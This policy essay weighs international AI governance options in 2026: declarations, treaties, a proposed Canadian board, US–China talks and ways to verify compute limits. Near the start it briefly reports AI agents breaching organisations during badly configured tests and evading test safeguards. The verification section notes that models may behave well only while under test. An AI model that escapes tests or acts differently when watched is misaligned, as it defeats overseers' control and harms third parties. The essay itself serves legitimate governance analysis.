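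Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. In another case, agents got into an Australian government portal.

These incidents were small compared with Chernobyl. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months of the explosion there, and the Soviet authorities evacuated roughly 115,000 people in 1986. The direct victim of the July attack was another technology company. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* observed last summer that new rules often follow disasters and that AI had not yet caused one.

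The AI incidents were also harder for other governments to investigate. After Chernobyl, other countries could measure the fallout within days, whatever the Soviet government admitted. Most evidence about an AI agent is in records that belong to the developer or the victim. According to Uuk, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

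Governments also face deliberate attacks. Shortly before 3 December, attackers using AI apparently got into Canadian federal systems, affecting at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said such attacks had made a global safety board more urgent (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). Rules on how developers test their models might prevent some of these attacks, but would do little about attackers who run a freely available model on their own computers.

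Governments also disagree about where the danger comes from. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC in November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He concluded that American laboratories had to stay ahead (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The Hugging Face attack is a clear counterexample, since the agents belonged to an American company. But a government that blames foreign models will see each new incident as a reason to compete harder. In 1986, by contrast, the leader of the country responsible for the accident called for an international regime.

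Other governments responded quickly to the incidents. About ten weeks after the July attack, around twenty of them signed a statement that mentioned AI systems evading test safeguards and gaining access to real systems.

### The texts on offer

| Text or body | Date | Participants | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature in September 2024 | Signatories include the United States, Britain and the EU | Treaty |
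| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First met in July 2026 | All UN members | Forum for discussion |
| Call for control of frontier AI models | 22 September 2026 | About 20 states and the European Commission | Political statement |
| Paris declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | Six states, ten companies and four other organisations | Political statement |
| Technology Stability Board | Proposed by Canada in September 2026 | None yet | Undecided |

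Of these five, the September statement contains the most demanding measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the statement's signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when a model's abilities passed an agreed threshold.

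Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the Netherlands were among the signatories. Stanciuc counts 21 countries, while Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses*, counts 20. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most signatories have no leading domestic developer to regulate.

France led the next attempt, the Paris declaration. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway joined it, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The companies that joined included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked four months earlier. Global News also names Japan as an endorser. According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026), Japan's prime minister attended the online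 meeting but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

Signatories of the Paris declaration agreed to work on common methods for evaluating models and managing their risks, on accountability, and on early warnings of serious incidents. They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare different companies' models. The companies that signed promised to allow some independent testing and to shut their systems down when something goes wrong (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration is not binding, and the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology lawyer at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without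 regulators to follow it up.

The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but its drafters were mainly concerned with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess and reduce AI's risks to these. The convention does not cover national defence, and each party can decide whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, and China took no part in the negotiations. A protocol could add limits on frontier models, as the Montreal Protocol added limits on chemicals, but it would need the consent of the governments that have avoided such limits elsewhere.

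The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules. Britain hopes to broker an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.

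More ambitious proposals have come from outside governments. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel prize winners and senior staff at AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). None of the texts in the table sets such red lines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

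Negotiators would therefore have plenty of material, though less than the nuclear negotiators had in 1986. The September statement refers to thresholds that nobody has agreed on yet. The American state laws and the European code would be more useful for drafting, because they already define serious incidents and set deadlines for reporting them.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, suggested the board in an interview in mid-September. He wanted something like the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members, which include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, watch for risks to the financial system and make recommendations that are not legally binding. A similar board for AI would not need a treaty, so a few governments could start it quickly.

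But Canada has also described a more powerful body. Solomon said in September that the board would evaluate models before companies released them (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The Financial Stability Board does not test a bank's products before customers can buy them. A board that tested models would need access to them, and most of the important ones belong to American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic might agree to give it access, since they have promised to allow some testing, but without a law they could stop cooperating.

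On 3 December a reporter asked Solomon whether governments had definitely decided to create the board. He replied that Canada was working with its allies.

### Consent in the United States

The US government has dealt with frontier developers mostly through voluntary promises and improvised orders. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It states that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A former government lawyer points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody can break a promise worded like this. The companies' only firm commitment is to meet regularly to set standards.

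The administration had acted much more forcefully in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable model, a version of the more powerful Mythos with added safeguards. The controls covered only foreigners, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company changed the safeguards. In the same month the administration asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an article by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

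So a president can delay a release without new legislation. But other governments cannot easily copy a rule that officials invent case by case, and Mint notes that the US government put Americans' access ahead of everyone else's. An executive order in June also set up a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, but taking part is voluntary.

Congress has not replaced these measures with a law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act in June (Khan 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The Senate commerce committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation that summer. Supporters of any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to introduce it again.

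In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres contributed to the result, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. In an October poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). The question was about the pace of development, so the result does not show that voters would accept an international inspector in an American data centre.

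Important companies seem less opposed to limits than coal companies were to climate policy. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that frontier development should be slower or better paced, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea. But Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports. He objected particularly to Anthropic's request for looser competition law so that companies could work together on safety. Smaller firms like Cohere may oppose an agreement that larger ones wrote, even if they share the concern about safety. (Cohere did sign the Paris declaration.)

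A Democratic Congress could not make a treaty on its own, because only the president can negotiate one and send it to the Senate. A party with 55 Senate seats would then still need 12 votes from the other side to reach two-thirds. Congress could pass a domestic law instead, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump's view therefore matters more than the election result until his term ends in January 2029.

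Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. In Shenzhen two months later he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. But he also said that he and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. These positions are compatible if Trump objects to a large international body but not to an arrangement with China. Such an arrangement would also avoid the objection behind the Byrd-Hagel resolution, that the United States would accept limits while China did not.

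### Consent in China

Chinese leaders face no opposition party or independent legislature that could block an agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but the party leadership decides policy. Even so, ratification is not automatic. China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it.

China has publicly favoured cooperation. In July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's domestic content rules are less useful as a model. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) highlights the requirement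 that generated content reflect "socialist core values", which no democratic government would want in a common text.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that China will treat any limit on its AI as arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe Soviet concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union. American officials have given China some grounds for that suspicion. Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding but insisted in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead, and his government had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit.

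Both countries also lack an obvious official to run the talks. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists nine American bodies with a relevant role and finds that none clearly controls model evaluations or release decisions. A similar number of Chinese ministries and agencies could claim a role. When the two countries held talks under Biden, China sent officials without technical backgrounds, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*.

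### The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. After their September summit, the White House promised in a fact sheet to hold another meeting by November and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

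The fact sheet does not specify which incidents either side should report or what a report should contain (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents at least listed what a state had to disclose. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, the company might need days to confirm that the agents were its own, and Washington might not want to admit anything before then. China might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack in the meantime. An early warning would be most useful in those first days, so the two governments would have to agree to report suspicions as well as confirmed facts.

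The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that in their published accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 one, but there is less evidence that both sides understand it the same way.

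"Involved" could describe both an officer who studies one proposed target for an hour and one who approves a hundred in a minute. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed either. Frudd also reports that in September the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

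### What outsiders could check

The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that officials could track. A few companies made most CFCs in large factories, sales left records, and scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers detected an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, years after every country was supposed to have stopped making it, and later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

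Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares AI with two Soviet missiles that had identical first stages, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by their neutron radiation. An AI model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of whether it would refuse an order or escalate a conflict, and the model may behave differently during testing.

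How much this matters depends on what governments promise each other.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test models and publish the results | Publication; auditors could repeat the tests | A company may choose easy tests, or a model may behave well only while under test |
| Declare or limit large training runs | Chip sales, electricity use and data centre records | Hidden sites, divided runs and more efficient methods |
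| Report serious incidents | Reports from victims, employees and auditors | Incidents that affect nobody outside the company |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Very little | The same software can advise an officer or replace one |

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The case is strongest for large training runs. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the American state laws. They would use roughly 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes. A country could not easily hide such a site from satellites or its own electricity company, although outsiders would still have to find out what the chips were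 doing.

Companies are developing tools to check whether AI chips are being used to train models. Lucid Computing is writing software that runs in a protected part of a chip and gives a yes or no answer on whether the chip is training a model. Amodo Design repeats part of a data centre's calculations and compares the results, so an auditor can confirm the site is running an approved model and not training a new one. Neither method works on a data centre that inspectors don't know about, and both need the operator's cooperation. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) adds that researchers at RAND think at least six kinds of checking would be needed, including interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. China may also distrust the tools. In 2025 it rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling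 them remotely.

The R Street Institute argues against signing any agreement with China. In its view, research that complies with an AI treaty looks just like research that breaks it, so an honest country would hold itself back while a dishonest one gained an advantage. The naval treaties of the 1920s limited warships by tonnage, and the Institute argues that AI has no equivalent measure. That is true of research and of a model's behaviour, but inspectors could measure computing power at any site they knew about and could enter.

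A different weakness of limits on computing power is that they become less useful as training methods improve. If the number of calculations needed to produce the same abilities halved each year, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2026 would take an eighth as many in 2029. A company could then train the model in about a week on the same chips without reaching the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more companies with harmless purposes.

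Inspection can also reveal too much. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could reassure the other side but could also spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Data centres raise the same difficulty, because one site may serve ordinary customers, train new models and handle work for an intelligence agency. Records detailed enough to prove compliance might show how a company builds its models or how quickly a country could expand its computing power.

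The article therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them, but would not have to stop them. Suppose each country values the warning at 5 and the harm from exposing some secrets at 2. Both would gain 3 by agreeing. But if one of them believes that secrecy gives it a 40 per cent chance of a permanent lead worth 10, agreeing would also mean giving up an expected 4, so it would do better to refuse. Better monitoring tools could reduce the harm from exposure, but they would not change a government's belief that it can win the race. Trump told reporters the day after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins".

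Work on verification can start before governments agree on anything. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to develop verification technology now, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They also want a larger American lead over China, to gain time and strengthen the American position in negotiations. China may respond by trying harder to catch up, which would give it more reason to keep inspectors out.
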